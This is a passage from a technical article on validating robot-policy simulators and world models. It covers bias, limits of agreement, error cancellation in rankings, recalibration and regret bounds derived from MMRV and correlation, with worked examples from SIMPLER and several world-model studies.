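The medical statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman made the general argument in *The Lancet* in 1986, writing about comparisons between a new measuring instrument and an established one. They pointed out that the two sets of readings correlate perfectly if they fall on any rising straight line, but agree only if they fall on the line where both instruments give the same reading. Researchers had often reported a high correlation as proof that the instruments were interchangeable. Correlation also increases with the range of patients in the sample, just as it does with the range of policies.

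They instead calculated the difference between the two readings for each patient and reported the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which they called the limits of agreement. For the Coke can task, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.076, so the limits are about −0.27 and +0.02. A policy's real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points below its simulated rate to 27 points above it. These limits are rough because they come from only six policies.

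The rank metrics contain no information about level at all, since no increasing transformation of the predicted rates changes them. These are SIMPLER's Coke can scores after three such transformations:

| Predicted rates | ρ, τ and MMRV | r | Bias | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.77, 0.60, 0.031 | 0.976 | −0.125 | 0.126 | 0.90 |
| Square root of each | Same | 0.98 | +0.020 | 0.055 | 0.97 |
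| Square of each | Same | 0.92 | −0.276 | 0.276 | 0.64 |
| One-tenth of each | Same | 0.976 | −0.592 | 0.592 | 0.04 |

The simulator in the last row predicts a success rate below 10% for every policy. The rank metrics alone don't distinguish it from the simulator in the second row, whose predictions are off by 5 or 6 percentage points on average.

SIMPLER's Coke can results in Isaac Sim are a less artificial example. Their r is 0.973, but the predicted success rates are on average 33 points too low, and the concordance is about 0.47.

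### How a shared error cancels

Let Eᵢ be the evaluator's error on policy i. The predicted gap between two policies is then

Pᵢ − Pⱼ = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) + (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

When a simulation ranks two policies, only the difference between its errors on them affects the order. The simulation underestimates RT-1-X by 19 points and Octo-Base by 12. Those errors differ by 7 points, too little to reverse the real gap of 47. The errors on the 15% and converged versions of RT-1 differ by 21 points, but the real gap is only 7, so the simulation puts them in the wrong order.

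Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trace this difference to individual steps. They use the reinforcement learning setting, where a policy collects a reward at each step and its value J is the expected sum of those rewards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step into the future. Without discounting, J equals the success rate if the only reward is 1 for completing the task.

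Write Ĵ for the value that the world model predicts. At each step, the model can misjudge the reward, and it can misjudge what happens next. The residual b combines the two:

b = (real reward − predicted reward) + γ × (average predicted value of the real next states − average predicted value of the model's next states)

An error in predicting what happens next therefore counts only as much as it changes the policy's expected future reward. If a world model draws a shadow in the wrong place but this doesn't affect later rewards, the residual is zero.

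By a standard result, the total error J − Ĵ for a policy is the average residual over the situations that the policy actually visits, divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting this equation for policy μ from the one for policy π gives the pairwise identity:

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = [average b for π − average b for μ] / (1 − γ)

The left side is the error in the predicted gap. If γ is 0.99 and the model underestimates the reward by 0.1 at every step, both policies' predicted values are 10 too low, but the predicted gap between them is exact.

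An error can fail to cancel for two reasons. The residuals may differ between the policies even in the same situation, because they depend on how each policy would continue. Or the residuals may be the same, but the policies spend their time in different situations, where the model is wrong by different amounts. Ariq and Ahmad derive an upper limit that includes both effects:

error in the gap ≤ [ε(π) + ε(μ) + (range of c) × D] / (1 − γ)

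In this formula, c is an error pattern common to both policies, each ε is the most that a policy's residual departs from that pattern, and D measures how differently the policies distribute their time over situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. For example, if the common error varies between 0.05 and 0.10, neither policy's residual departs from it, and D is 0.1, then each policy's value is between 5 and 10 too low, but the gap between them is off by at most 0.5.

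The mathematics is elementary, and Ariq and Ahmad don't present either step as a new lemma. It is useful for predicting when a poor model should still rank policies well. A developer usually can't calculate the limit, because it depends on how the real world behaves in every situation.

### A test with 45 policies on each task

Their experiment used two simulated control tasks, a running "cheetah" and a walking figure. The reference was the physics simulator MuJoCo, not a real robot. For each task, they trained policies with three learning algorithms and three random seeds and kept five checkpoints from each run, which gave 45 policies. Their world model was a group of five neural networks trained on 500,000 recorded steps. They ran each policy 128 times in the world model and 50 times in MuJoCo, for 500 steps per episode.

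The rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.962 for the cheetah (about 19 of 990 pairs misordered) and 0.800 for the walker (about 99 of 990).

They measured cancellation by dividing the error in each predicted gap by the sum of the two policies' separate errors. A ratio of 0 means complete cancellation, and 1 means none. They had expected the most cancellation between checkpoints from the same training run, which tend to behave alike.

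| Pairs of policies | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Same training run | 0.674 | 0.106 |
| Different algorithms | 0.624 | 0.165 |
| Different random seeds | 0.608 | 0.193 |

The prediction held for the walker, where the world model misordered 4.4% of same-run pairs and 19.1% of pairs with different seeds. On the cheetah task the order was reversed, and errors cancelled least in same-run pairs.

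Both same-run ratios are below 0.7, the threshold Ariq and Ahmad set in advance, so they count both tasks as successes. But that threshold is too high. Two unrelated errors, each normally distributed around zero, would give a ratio of about 0.71, because they have the same sign half the time by chance. The cheetah result is therefore weak evidence that the errors are shared.

The cheetah task also has the better ranking despite the weaker cancellation, probably because its world model was more accurate. Its policies' returns ranged from 40.1 to 115.5 in MuJoCo and from 40.7 to 111.8 in the world model. For the walker, the best return was 171.0 in MuJoCo but only 136.5 in the world model. A high τ can thus come from small errors or from large shared ones, and τ alone doesn't distinguish the two.

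The world model's ranking was less reliable at the top. Ariq and Ahmad drew random pools of candidates and picked the policy with the highest predicted return from each. For the walker, the average normalized loss from this choice rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a policy whose return the model greatly overestimates. On the cheetah task, the loss was close to zero throughout.

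Even when the model's errors on two policies cancel on average, they may not match in individual episodes. When two policies started from the same initial state, the correlation between the model's errors on them was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker, because different policies soon move differently and the model then makes different mistakes. Starting both policies from the same state therefore changed the uncertainty of a comparison by less than 3%. One procedure ranked policies in the world model but eliminated them using only MuJoCo episodes. Even at the largest budget tested, it could certify a decision in 13.2% of cheetah cases and no walker cases.

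### When errors stop being shared

Optimizing a policy against the evaluator can stop the evaluator's errors from cancelling when policies are compared. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained them for another 500 steps inside the fixed world model. In MuJoCo, the average return fell by 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker, while the world model predicted drops of only 4.6 and 17.5. In one case, the MuJoCo return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. The model overestimated the original policy's return by 42.8 and the new policy's by 222.9, so a comparison of their predicted returns would have favored the worse policy.

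Policies of different kinds can also react differently to the same flaw in a simulator. In SIMPLER's Coke can scene, Li and colleagues varied the color of the simulated arm. Depending on the color, RT-1-X succeeded in 51% to 65% of trials and Octo-Base in 0% to 29%. Octo-Base never succeeded with the original, untuned arm. An inaccurate arm color would therefore lower RT-1-X's score moderately but reduce Octo-Base's to zero. Both policies were also sensitive to the physical arm's appearance. When operators covered it in gift wrap, Octo-Base fell from 29% to 0% and RT-1-X from 76% to 52%.

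A simulation's error can differ even between closely related policies. For the three RT-1 checkpoints in the Coke can table, which come from the same model, the error ranges from −21 points to almost zero.

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a simulator's errors can also differ in size between policies. A simulator that makes a task too hard can underestimate a 90% success rate by up to 90 percentage points, but a 10% rate by at most 10. The ranking may still be correct, but the predicted gaps between policies shrink.

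### SIMPLER's drawer scenes

Both outcomes appear in one of SIMPLER's ablations, a test that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It is the test of seven drawer scenes mentioned earlier, in which five scenes had the same MMRV of 0.087 despite quite different average errors. The scenes combined different backgrounds, drawer textures and robot textures. This is the one with the largest mean absolute error (0.328), which had realistic textures on the drawer and robot but an artificial background:

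| Policy | Opening: real, simulated | Error | Closing: real, simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (converged) | 0.815, 0.407 | −0.408 | 0.926, 0.667 | −0.259 |
| RT-1 (15% of training) | 0.704, 0.259 | −0.445 | 0.889, 0.481 | −0.408 |
| RT-1-X | 0.519, 0.111 | −0.408 | 0.741, 0.778 | +0.037 |

For opening drawers, the simulation underestimates every policy's success rate by 41 to 45 points but ranks the policies perfectly. For closing them, the errors vary so much between policies that the worst policy on the real robot ranks first in simulation. The two tasks use the same scene and policies and differ only in the direction the drawer has to move, so it would have been hard to predict which ranking to trust.

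A developer who tunes a simulator with MMRV alone could also miss improvements in its accuracy. In the ablation, adding a photograph of the real background to a scene with no visual matching reduced the mean absolute error from 0.272 to 0.198 but did not change MMRV. Only the full combination of background, drawer and robot textures improved both metrics, reducing the mean absolute error to 0.136 and MMRV to 0.050.

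Li and colleagues tested absolute agreement separately, using the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether each policy's successes and failures in real and simulated trials could come from the same distribution. Of the 24 combinations of policy and task on the Google Robot, eight differed significantly, three each for the Coke can and move-near tasks and two for the drawers.

They treat the remaining combinations as evidence that the simulation is effective, but a nonsignificant result may only mean that there were too few trials. On the Coke can task, the test showed no significant difference for any policy in either of the can's two lying positions, with 25 real trials each. With all 75 trials combined, three of the six policies differed significantly. On the WidowX spoon task, no policy differed significantly, although Octo-Base succeeded in 33% of its 24 real trials and 12.5% of its simulated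 ones. A confidence interval for the difference would be more informative because it would show how large an error is consistent with the data.

### World models compared with real robots

For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind researchers ran eight policies on a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then repeated each combination in the Veo world model from the same first camera images. The world model ranked the policies accurately and its scores had a strong linear relationship with the real ones, but its predicted success rates were again lower than the real rates.

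The researchers also changed the scenes. For the policy that did best in the standard scenes, the model predicted that extra objects on the table would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. This order matched the real trials. Over the four kinds of change, the MMRV was 0.06 and r was 0.86, but the predicted success rates were again too low.

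The paper refers to its list of the model's limitations to explain the low predicted success rates. The most plausible cause on the list is that the model poorly simulates contact between the gripper and small objects, so a good grasp may fail in the video. Episodes also last only eight seconds, but that would lower the predicted rates only if the real robots had more time. The researchers didn't test either explanation. All eight policies are variants of one design, which makes shared errors more likely, and the good ranking may not extend to policies from other developers.

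World models can also overestimate success rates. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* compared a world model with a real surgical robot on four suturing tasks, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. The six policies came from three model families, each with half and full training, and had ten real trials per task. The world model overestimated their success rates by 14 percentage points on average (95% interval 8 to 20). In some generated videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that was not properly aligned with it.

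The developers suspected that a model trained mostly on successful attempts learns to expect success. They trained a second version without any recordings of failures:

| Training data | Bias | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | +0.140 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Successes only | +0.325 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Removing the failures from the training data more than doubled the bias but had little effect on MMRV. For knot tying, the version trained only on successes ranked the policies better, with an MMRV of 0.017 against 0.050. With ten real trials per policy, small differences in MMRV mean little, but the 95% intervals for the two biases don't overlap. A hospital that relied on the successes-only version would expect about one more success in every three attempts than the robot achieves.

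### World models compared with another simulator

The next two studies used a simulator as the reference, so their errors measure disagreement with that simulator and not with a physical robot.

*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of one policy from the same 300 starting states in its world model and in the LIBERO simulator. Its baseline was a publicly released video model already adapted to LIBERO.

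| World model | r | ρ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.8 points |
| Baseline | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8.3 points |

Although the baseline had a high correlation (r = 0.91), its errors grew with the quality of the policy. The three best policies succeeded in 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of LIBERO episodes, but the baseline predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. It therefore underestimated them by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, and ranked the best policy last of the three. Davies and colleagues rightly object that such an evaluator is of limited use for choosing between checkpoints, since the choice that matters is among the good ones.

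They also trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. In Ariq and Ahmad's test, by contrast, further training inside the world model made policies worse. Policies can evidently be trained to some extent inside a more accurate world model without getting worse, though Davies and colleagues kept the training short.

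The DreamTrue project shows how bias and mean absolute error can differ. Li and colleagues (a different group from SIMPLER's) compared its predictions with the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting. The bias was only +0.42 percentage points, but the mean absolute error was 7.08 points. There were 240 attempts in 24 conditions, or ten per condition, so the bias amounts to one extra success in the whole test. The mean absolute error amounts to 17 successes, adding up the overestimates and underestimates in each condition. The bias was near zero because these errors almost cancelled out, so it is little guide to the accuracy of any one of the 24 success rates.

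The baseline in that comparison had a mean absolute error of 12.92 points, and its fitted line was predicted rate = 0.919 × reference rate + 0.087. On this line, a policy that always failed would score about 9%, because the baseline's videos sometimes showed a successful grasp where the gripper had missed. DreamTrue's line, predicted rate = 1.032 × reference rate − 0.009, is very close to the line where the two rates are equal.

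### Can a fitted line recover the real rates?

If an evaluator's scores are wrong in a regular way, a developer could fit a line to policies with known real success rates and use it to convert new scores. Statisticians call this recalibration. For the Coke can task, the best-fitting line is

estimated real rate = 0.138 + 0.974 × predicted rate

The linear correction removes the bias completely and reduces the mean absolute error from 0.126 to 0.054. But this probably overstates its accuracy, because the line was fitted to the same six policies. A fairer test is to leave out each policy in turn and estimate it from a line fitted to the other five. The mean absolute error is then 0.081, which is still better than no correction.

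The average includes one bad failure, however. The converged RT-1 had a success rate of 0.857 in simulation and 0.853 in reality, but a line fitted to the other five policies converts 0.857 into 1.04, which is impossible. Those five policies all did worse in simulation than in reality, so the line adds an upward correction that the converged RT-1 doesn't need. A curve that stays between 0 and 1 would avoid the impossible value but would still overestimate the real rate.

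Nobody could have identified this exception from the simulated scores. The correction assumes that the evaluator will be wrong about a new policy in the same way as about the old ones, which is the shared error described in earlier sections. If we treat the six policies as a random sample with normally distributed errors, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh policy is about 25 points either side of the line, even though r is 0.976. A buyer would learn little from such a wide interval about whether a policy succeeds 70% or 90% of the time.

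The line also needs real data from the same task. SIMPLER's line for the Coke can task uses data from 450 real trials. Applied to the move-near task, it reduces the mean absolute error from 0.157 to 0.112, but it makes the estimates for two of the six policies much worse. RT-2-X's overestimate grows from 5 points to 16. On the WidowX eggplant task, where the simulation already overestimates success, the line raises the estimates further. It changes Octo-Base's simulated rate from 43% to 56%, when its real rate is 23%.

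Recalibrating the scores with an increasing line or curve also cannot correct the order of the policies. The best three Coke can policies remain in reverse order, and PrimeSim's baseline would still put the best policy last of its top three. If an evaluator gives nearly the same score to policies with different real success rates, the scores lack the information needed to separate them.

Recalibration is most defensible when a developer tests a series of similar checkpoints on one task, has real results for several earlier ones across a wide range of success rates, and checks the fitted line on checkpoints not used to fit it. It is riskier for a new policy design or a policy trained inside the evaluator. In those cases, it is safer to base the correction on real trials of the new policy itself. A later section explains how to combine these trials with matched simulated ones.

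## What a reported metric says about choosing a policy

Selection regret is the difference in real success rate between the best available policy and the one the evaluator ranks first. The evaluator's scores affect it only by determining which policy ranks first, so regret can be zero even if the evaluator underestimates every policy's success rate by 30 points. An evaluator whose scores correlate highly with real success rates can still produce large regret if it ranks a much worse policy first.

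### Regret on the Coke can task

If a is the policy with the highest predicted success rate, then

regret = highest real rate of any policy − Rₐ

On SIMPLER's Coke can task, the simulation ranks the converged RT-1 first, so the regret is 0.920 − 0.853 = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. Picking one of the six policies at random would give an average regret of 27.6 points.

Regret is easy to interpret, but it is an unreliable measure of an evaluator because it depends on a single choice. If the converged RT-1 had scored just over 7 points lower in simulation, RT-2-X would have ranked first and the regret would have been 1.3 points. Choosing the highest score also tends to favor policies that the evaluator overrates, and the converged RT-1 is the only one of the six policies that this simulation doesn't underestimate.

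### One policy per task, one for all tasks, or a shortlist

With several tasks, a developer can use the evaluator to choose a policy for each task and let the robot switch between them. More often the robot runs a single policy, and the developer picks the one with the highest average predicted rate. A more cautious developer uses the evaluator only to shortlist policies, then tests those on the real robot.

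In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (November 2026), Michele Viola calculates the regret of these decisions for published validations. The table below shows the losses from choosing a policy for each of SIMPLER's Google Robot tasks. The last column gives the loss from running the converged RT-1, which has the best real-world average, on every task.

| Task | Best policy | Choice with matched scenes | Choice with visual variants | Converged RT-1 everywhere |
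|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | RT-1 (15%) | RT-1 (converged), 0.067 | RT-1 (converged), 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Move one object near another | RT-2-X | RT-2-X, 0 | RT-2-X, 0 | 0.100 |
| Open or close a drawer | RT-1 (converged) | RT-1 (converged), 0 | RT-2-X, 0.389 | 0 |
| Put an apple in a drawer | RT-1-X | RT-1-X, 0 | RT-2-X, 0.333 | 0.222 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.017** | **0.197** | **0.097** |

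With matched scenes, choosing a policy for each task is much better than using one policy for every task. With visual variants, choosing by task loses 19.7 points per task, twice as much as using the converged RT-1 for every task. This comparison slightly favors the single policy, because finding the one with the best average requires real trials. But using RT-2-X, which has the highest average score with visual variants, for every task would still have lost less, at 18.4 points.

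The results are better when the developer needs only one policy. The converged RT-1 ranks first in the matched scenes and is the right choice. RT-2-X ranks first in the visual variants, but its real average is 8.7 points lower. The converged RT-1 ranks second in the variants, so real tests of the top two could have corrected the mistake.

### Regret at k

Regret at k is the gap between the best policy overall and the best one on the evaluator's shortlist of k. On the Coke can task, it is 6.7 points for a shortlist of one, 1.3 for two and 0 for three.

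The measure is well established in off-policy evaluation, which uses recordings of other policies to estimate how well a policy would do. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi et al., 2021) reports absolute error, rank correlation and regret at k. The reference values come from running each policy in a simulator for at least 1,000 episodes.

Different methods did best on different metrics. On the harder of the benchmark's two sets of tasks, a method that trains a neural network to predict future rewards had the lowest absolute error and the lowest regret at 1, but importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would be likely to take, had a higher rank correlation. Reporting only one of these metrics could therefore make either method look better, depending on which one was chosen. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), a more recent study, still reports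 an error measure, Spearman correlation and regret at 1.

### How risky a shortlist is

Regret at k ignores all but the best policy on the shortlist, even though somebody has to run the others on a real robot too. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two evaluators with the same squared error, the same rank correlation (0.413) and no regret at 1. One underestimates some good policies. The other overestimates some bad ones, so its top three include policies that would do badly in a real test.

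Their measure, SharpeRatio@k, adapts a formula that investors use to compare portfolios:

SharpeRatio@k = (value of the best shortlisted policy − value of the current policy) / standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' values

The ratio uses only real values. Suppose one evaluator's shortlist for the Coke can task contains the three best policies, and another's contains RT-1 at 15% of training, the converged RT-1 and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint. Both shortlists have a regret at 3 of zero. But the standard deviation of the real success rates is 0.03 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the first has a ratio about 12 times as high. The difference matters in practice because SIMPLER's operators stopped testing the earliest checkpoint on drawers for fear of damage.

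A standard deviation is a crude measure of risk because it also rises when one policy is much better than the rest. The lowest real success rate on the shortlist would be easier to interpret. For safety-critical uses, *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) suggests scoring shortlists on the policies' worst outcomes instead of their averages.

### Deriving a limit on regret from MMRV

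Most robot validations don't report regret, but many report the mean maximum rank violation, which is each policy's largest rank violation, averaged over all policies. Viola shows that this metric gives an upper bound on the regret of choosing a policy for each task.

Take one task on which a single policy, a, has the highest predicted rate. Let b be the policy that is really best, and let g = R_b − Rₐ be the regret. If g is above zero, the evaluator has put a and b in the wrong order, so their rank violation is g. The largest violation for a is therefore at least g, and so is the largest violation for b. These two policies alone contribute at least 2g to the sum that MMRV divides by K. MMRV is therefore at least 2g/K, which gives

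regret ≤ (K/2) × MMRV

If a and b tie for the highest predicted rate, the tie counts as a violation for only one of them, and the limit doubles to K × MMRV. With several tasks, the inequality holds for each task and therefore for the averages.

The Coke can task has six policies (K = 6) and an MMRV of 0.031, so the regret can't exceed 0.093. The actual regret is 0.067. SIMPLER's carrot task has three policies and an MMRV of 0.111, which gives a limit of 0.167. The actual regret reaches that limit when Octo-Small is chosen over Octo-Base based on the simulation. On the move-near task, the limit is 0.333, but the actual regret is zero because the misordered policies are at the bottom of the ranking.

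Adding policies that never move the arm, which lowers MMRV as described earlier, doesn't lower this limit, because K rises in proportion.

SimFoundry's average MMRV of 0.018 covers seven tasks. In the values Viola collected, throwing away trash has an MMRV of 0.067 with three policies, and the other six tasks have 0.016 or less. If no policies tie for first place, the limit implies that a developer could lose at most 10 points on the trash task and at most 4 on any of the others.

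### Why r guarantees so little

An evaluator can choose a much worse policy without lowering r by much. Suppose the best policy's real success rate is g higher than another's, and the evaluator predicts the midpoint for both. Each prediction is off by g/2, so the squared errors add up to g²/2, which is only 0.02 for a gap of 20 percentage points. The two policies are then tied, and a tiny further error can make the evaluator choose the worse one.

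How much squared error a given r allows depends on K. The quantity 1 − r² is the share of the variation in real rates that remains unexplained after the best shift and rescaling of the predictions. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their squared deviations from the mean can total at most K/4 per task. The evaluator can therefore have a squared error of up to K(1 − r²)/4 per task. Setting g²/2 equal to this amount gives

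regret ≤ √[K(1 − r²)/2]

For K = 6 and r = 0.976, the limit is 0.38. A more careful version of the argument gives a worst case between 0.32 and 0.35.

When the limit reaches 1, r doesn't rule out even the worst choice, a policy that always fails over one that always succeeds. In the simple formula, this happens when 1 − r² reaches 2/K. The exact threshold is somewhat higher because the real rates vary most when about half the policies always succeed, and a failing policy must then score above all of them in simulation, which takes more error than scoring above one. Viola proves that r guarantees nothing unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. An r of 0.9 therefore guarantees nothing once there are 15 policies.

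| Policies | r guarantees nothing at or below | r that guarantees a loss of at most 5 points | MMRV that guarantees the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.99935 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.99949 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.99975 | 0.010 |

The last column assumes that no policies tie for first place. Rank correlations pooled over all tasks give even weaker guarantees than r. With five policies, a five-point guarantee requires a Kendall's τ of 0.9998 or a Spearman's ρ of 0.999996.

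These limits use only the reported number and K. A reader who also has the table of real rates can work out which choices the number rules out. For the Coke can task, the same method gives:

| What the reader knows | Largest regret allowed by r = 0.976 | Largest regret allowed by MMRV = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| The number and K only | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.093 |
| The number and the real rates | 0.160 | 0.067 |

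Even when the real success rates are known, the reported r is consistent with the simulation ranking RT-1-X, the fourth-best policy, first. The reported MMRV rules out any first-ranked policy worse than the one the simulation actually ranked first.

### The right order on every task and the wrong policy overall

Viola illustrates the difference between the decisions with three policies, A, B and C, three tasks and three evaluators.

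| Evaluator | r | MMRV | Loss when choosing for each task | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 0.044 | 0.067 | Chooses the wrong policy on one task |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.133 | 0.200 | Chooses the wrong policy on all three tasks |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0 | 0 | Has the lowest-performing policy, B, highest on average |

Evaluators 1 and 2 have the same r to three digits, but relying on one loses three times as much as relying on the other. MMRV reflects this difference exactly, since each loss is 3/2 times the evaluator's MMRV. But a developer who wanted one policy for all tasks and relied on evaluator 3 would choose B, whose real average is 20 points below the best, even though evaluator 3 has an MMRV of zero.

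A smaller example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The evaluator makes task 1 much too hard and task 2 much too easy:

| Policy | Real rates on tasks 1 and 2 | Real average | Predicted rates | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.0 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0, 0.9 | 0.45 |

The evaluator correctly ranks X first on task 1 and Y first on task 2. But it understates X's advantage and overstates Y's, and the average across tasks depends on the size of these differences. MMRV, pairwise accuracy and average within-task correlations don't detect this error, because rescaling one task's scores leaves them unchanged.

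How much success a wrong choice of policy could lose depends on the policies' real success rates. An evaluator that ranks the policies correctly on every task can never give the highest average to a policy that another policy beats on every task. On SIMPLER's four Google Robot tasks, such an evaluator could lose at most 8.7 points, by choosing RT-2-X. For the three policies in the WorldGym validation, it could lose up to 52 points.

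Pooled r mixes differences between tasks with differences between policies. That mixing, which earlier sections criticized, is an advantage when choosing a policy, because a policy's average depends on both. WorldGym's pooled r of 0.785, together with the table of real rates, is enough to guarantee that the evaluator chooses the best single policy.

### What published validations guarantee

Viola collected 52 validations from eleven robot papers, which report 51 Pearson correlations and 48 values of MMRV. None of the correlations guarantees a loss of five points or less when choosing a policy for each task, and thirteen guarantee nothing about the loss. The highest correlation, 0.995 for one SimFoundry task with five policies, still allows a loss of at least 14.4 points.

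MMRV does better, but it guarantees a loss of at most five points in only 7 of the 48 validations, or 14 if no policies tie for first place. The problem is therefore partly that the evaluators make large errors, not only that researchers report the wrong metric.

Eleven further comparisons, eight of them for robots, have complete tables of real and predicted results. MMRV gives a tighter limit than r in all eleven. In four, choosing a policy separately for each task did worse than always using the best single policy. In the most extreme case, which compares SIMPLER with the real trials from AutoEval, choosing by task lost 41.5 points on average, against 25.5 for the single policy.

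### How pessimistic the limits are

The limits are worst cases across every evaluator that could have the reported value, including unrealistic ones, so they don't predict the actual loss. For SIMPLER's Google Robot tasks with matched scenes, the limit is 33.5 points per task when calculated from r and the real success rates, and 12.8 when MMRV replaces r. The observed loss from choosing policies with the simulation was 1.7 points per task.

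Typical random errors cause far less regret than the worst case. Small errors only reverse the order of policies that perform similarly, so as errors shrink, wrong choices become rarer and lose less performance. The expected regret therefore falls at least as fast as the square of the error size, while the limit from r falls only in proportion to the error size. In Viola's simulations on nine published tables, described earlier, the limit from r rose from 31 to 180 times the expected regret as the typical error fell from 0.08 to 0.01, and the limit from MMRV rose from 4.6 to 6.5 times. So a large limit calculated from r is poor evidence that an evaluator is bad, and the better the evaluator, the more the limit overstates the expected regret in relative terms.

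However, a simulator's errors are often not independent noise. With visual variants, SIMPLER ranked RT-2-X first on both drawer tasks, where its real success rates were 39 and 33 points below the best policy's. A correlation alone doesn't show whether an evaluator makes small random errors or a few large systematic ones. The worst case is the right standard for claiming that the evaluator is safe to rely on, but not for predicting how much performance a developer will lose by using it.

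The robot data are also limited. No robot table in the set has more than 6 policies or 17 tasks, and on five of the nine tables of real results (robot and otherwise), one policy is best on at least three-quarters of the tasks, so there is little to gain from switching. To test the ideas on more data, Viola ran four audits in other fields. Each compared many evaluators by how closely a metric's ranking of them matched their actual regret, as measured by Kendall's τ:

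| Audit | Policies | τ for r | τ for MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores for translations | 10–20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Small language models used to choose training data | 25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Models that choose the best of several answers | 32 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Quick tests of neural network designs | 15,625 | 0.35 | −0.04 |

MMRV predicted regret better than r in three audits, though only slightly for the answer-choosing models, and worse for network designs. This is probably because nearly all of the average over the 15,625 candidate designs comes from ones that nobody would choose. In that audit, the share of the true top 100 that a test identified predicted the regret of training the test's top 100 much better (τ = 0.79). Pairwise accuracy also predicted regret better than MMRV for translations (0.56) and for choosing answers (0.86), even though its worst-case limit is looser.

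Another result counts against relying on MMRV's tighter limit. In 55 cases, the same translation metric appeared in two consecutive years. The second year's regret stayed within the first year's MMRV limit in 39 of the 55 cases, and within the looser limit from r in 53. Neither limit was guaranteed to hold, because the translation systems and texts had changed between the years.

### Other policies and other tasks

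A limit for six policies may not hold for a developer choosing between two of them. With matched scenes, choosing with SIMPLER loses 1.7 points per task when all six Google Robot policies are available, but 14.2 when only the worst pair for each task is available. For moving objects, that pair is Octo-Base and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint, whose misordering didn't affect the choice when better policies were available. Viola therefore also proposes reporting the largest single rank violation on each task, averaged over tasks, because it equals the loss for the worst pair.

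Guarantees are harder to give for new policies. A new policy that always fails on the robot but gets the highest score in simulation would break any guarantee based on earlier policies. If we treat the new policy as drawn from the same population as the K tested ones, the chance that it is the one exception is 1 in K + 1. A guarantee with 95% confidence that always rules out some loss therefore needs at least 19 tested policies. This is again a worst case. When Viola left out one translation system at a time, limits calculated from the others covered the regret in about 99% of cases.

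Guaranteeing at most five points on new tasks with 95% confidence takes 120 validation tasks if the evaluator makes no wrong choices on them, and 333 if the limit on those tasks is two points. The guarantee also requires the validation tasks to be a random sample of the tasks the robot will face, but researchers usually pick benchmark tasks by hand.

### What the number of trials allows

The limits so far treat the measured real rates as exact. When Viola instead let each true rate lie anywhere in its 95% confidence interval, no choice of policy in four real-robot experiments was guaranteed to lose five points or less, even with a perfect evaluator. The lowest guaranteed maximum loss was 8 points per task for AutoEval, 14 for SIMPLER's Google Robot tasks, and 21 to 22 for WorldGym and SIMPLER's WidowX tasks.

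Those figures assume the measurement errors all fall in the least favorable direction. With SIMPLER's Google Robot trial counts, a developer who repeated the real trials and chose the policy that scored best on each task would lose at most five points about 91% of the time.

The predicted rates are uncertain too. AutoEval's automatic scoring ranked the best policy first on every task, but with 50 trials per policy and task, the confidence intervals for both sets of rates rule out only losses of 30 points or more. Ruling out losses of five points or more would take about 1,000 trials per policy and task, if the rates stayed the same.

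Real tests of a shortlist reduce the dependence on the evaluator. To be 95% sure of choosing a single policy within five points of the best on average, Viola's formula for testing k policies requires

real trials per policy = ln[(k − 1)/0.05] / 0.05²

Testing all six Google Robot policies would take 1,844 trials each, rounded up to divide evenly among the four tasks. Testing only the top four from matched scenes would take 1,640 each, which reduces the total by 41%, from 11,064 to 6,560. The formula is conservative, but both per-policy figures are far above the 216 trials per policy that Li and colleagues planned across these tasks. The reduction also depends on the developer choosing the top four from exact rates, and the published rates aren't exact.

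### What a validation should publish

Viola proposes a standard list of results that would let readers calculate the possible loss for their own decision.

| What to publish | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full tables of real and predicted results, the number of trials behind each real rate, and the regret of each decision | Calculating the limits for any of the metrics |
| If the tables are unavailable: MMRV, K, and whether one policy has the highest score on each task | Limiting the loss when choosing a policy for each task |
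| Each policy's real and predicted average | Choosing one policy for all tasks, or a shortlist |
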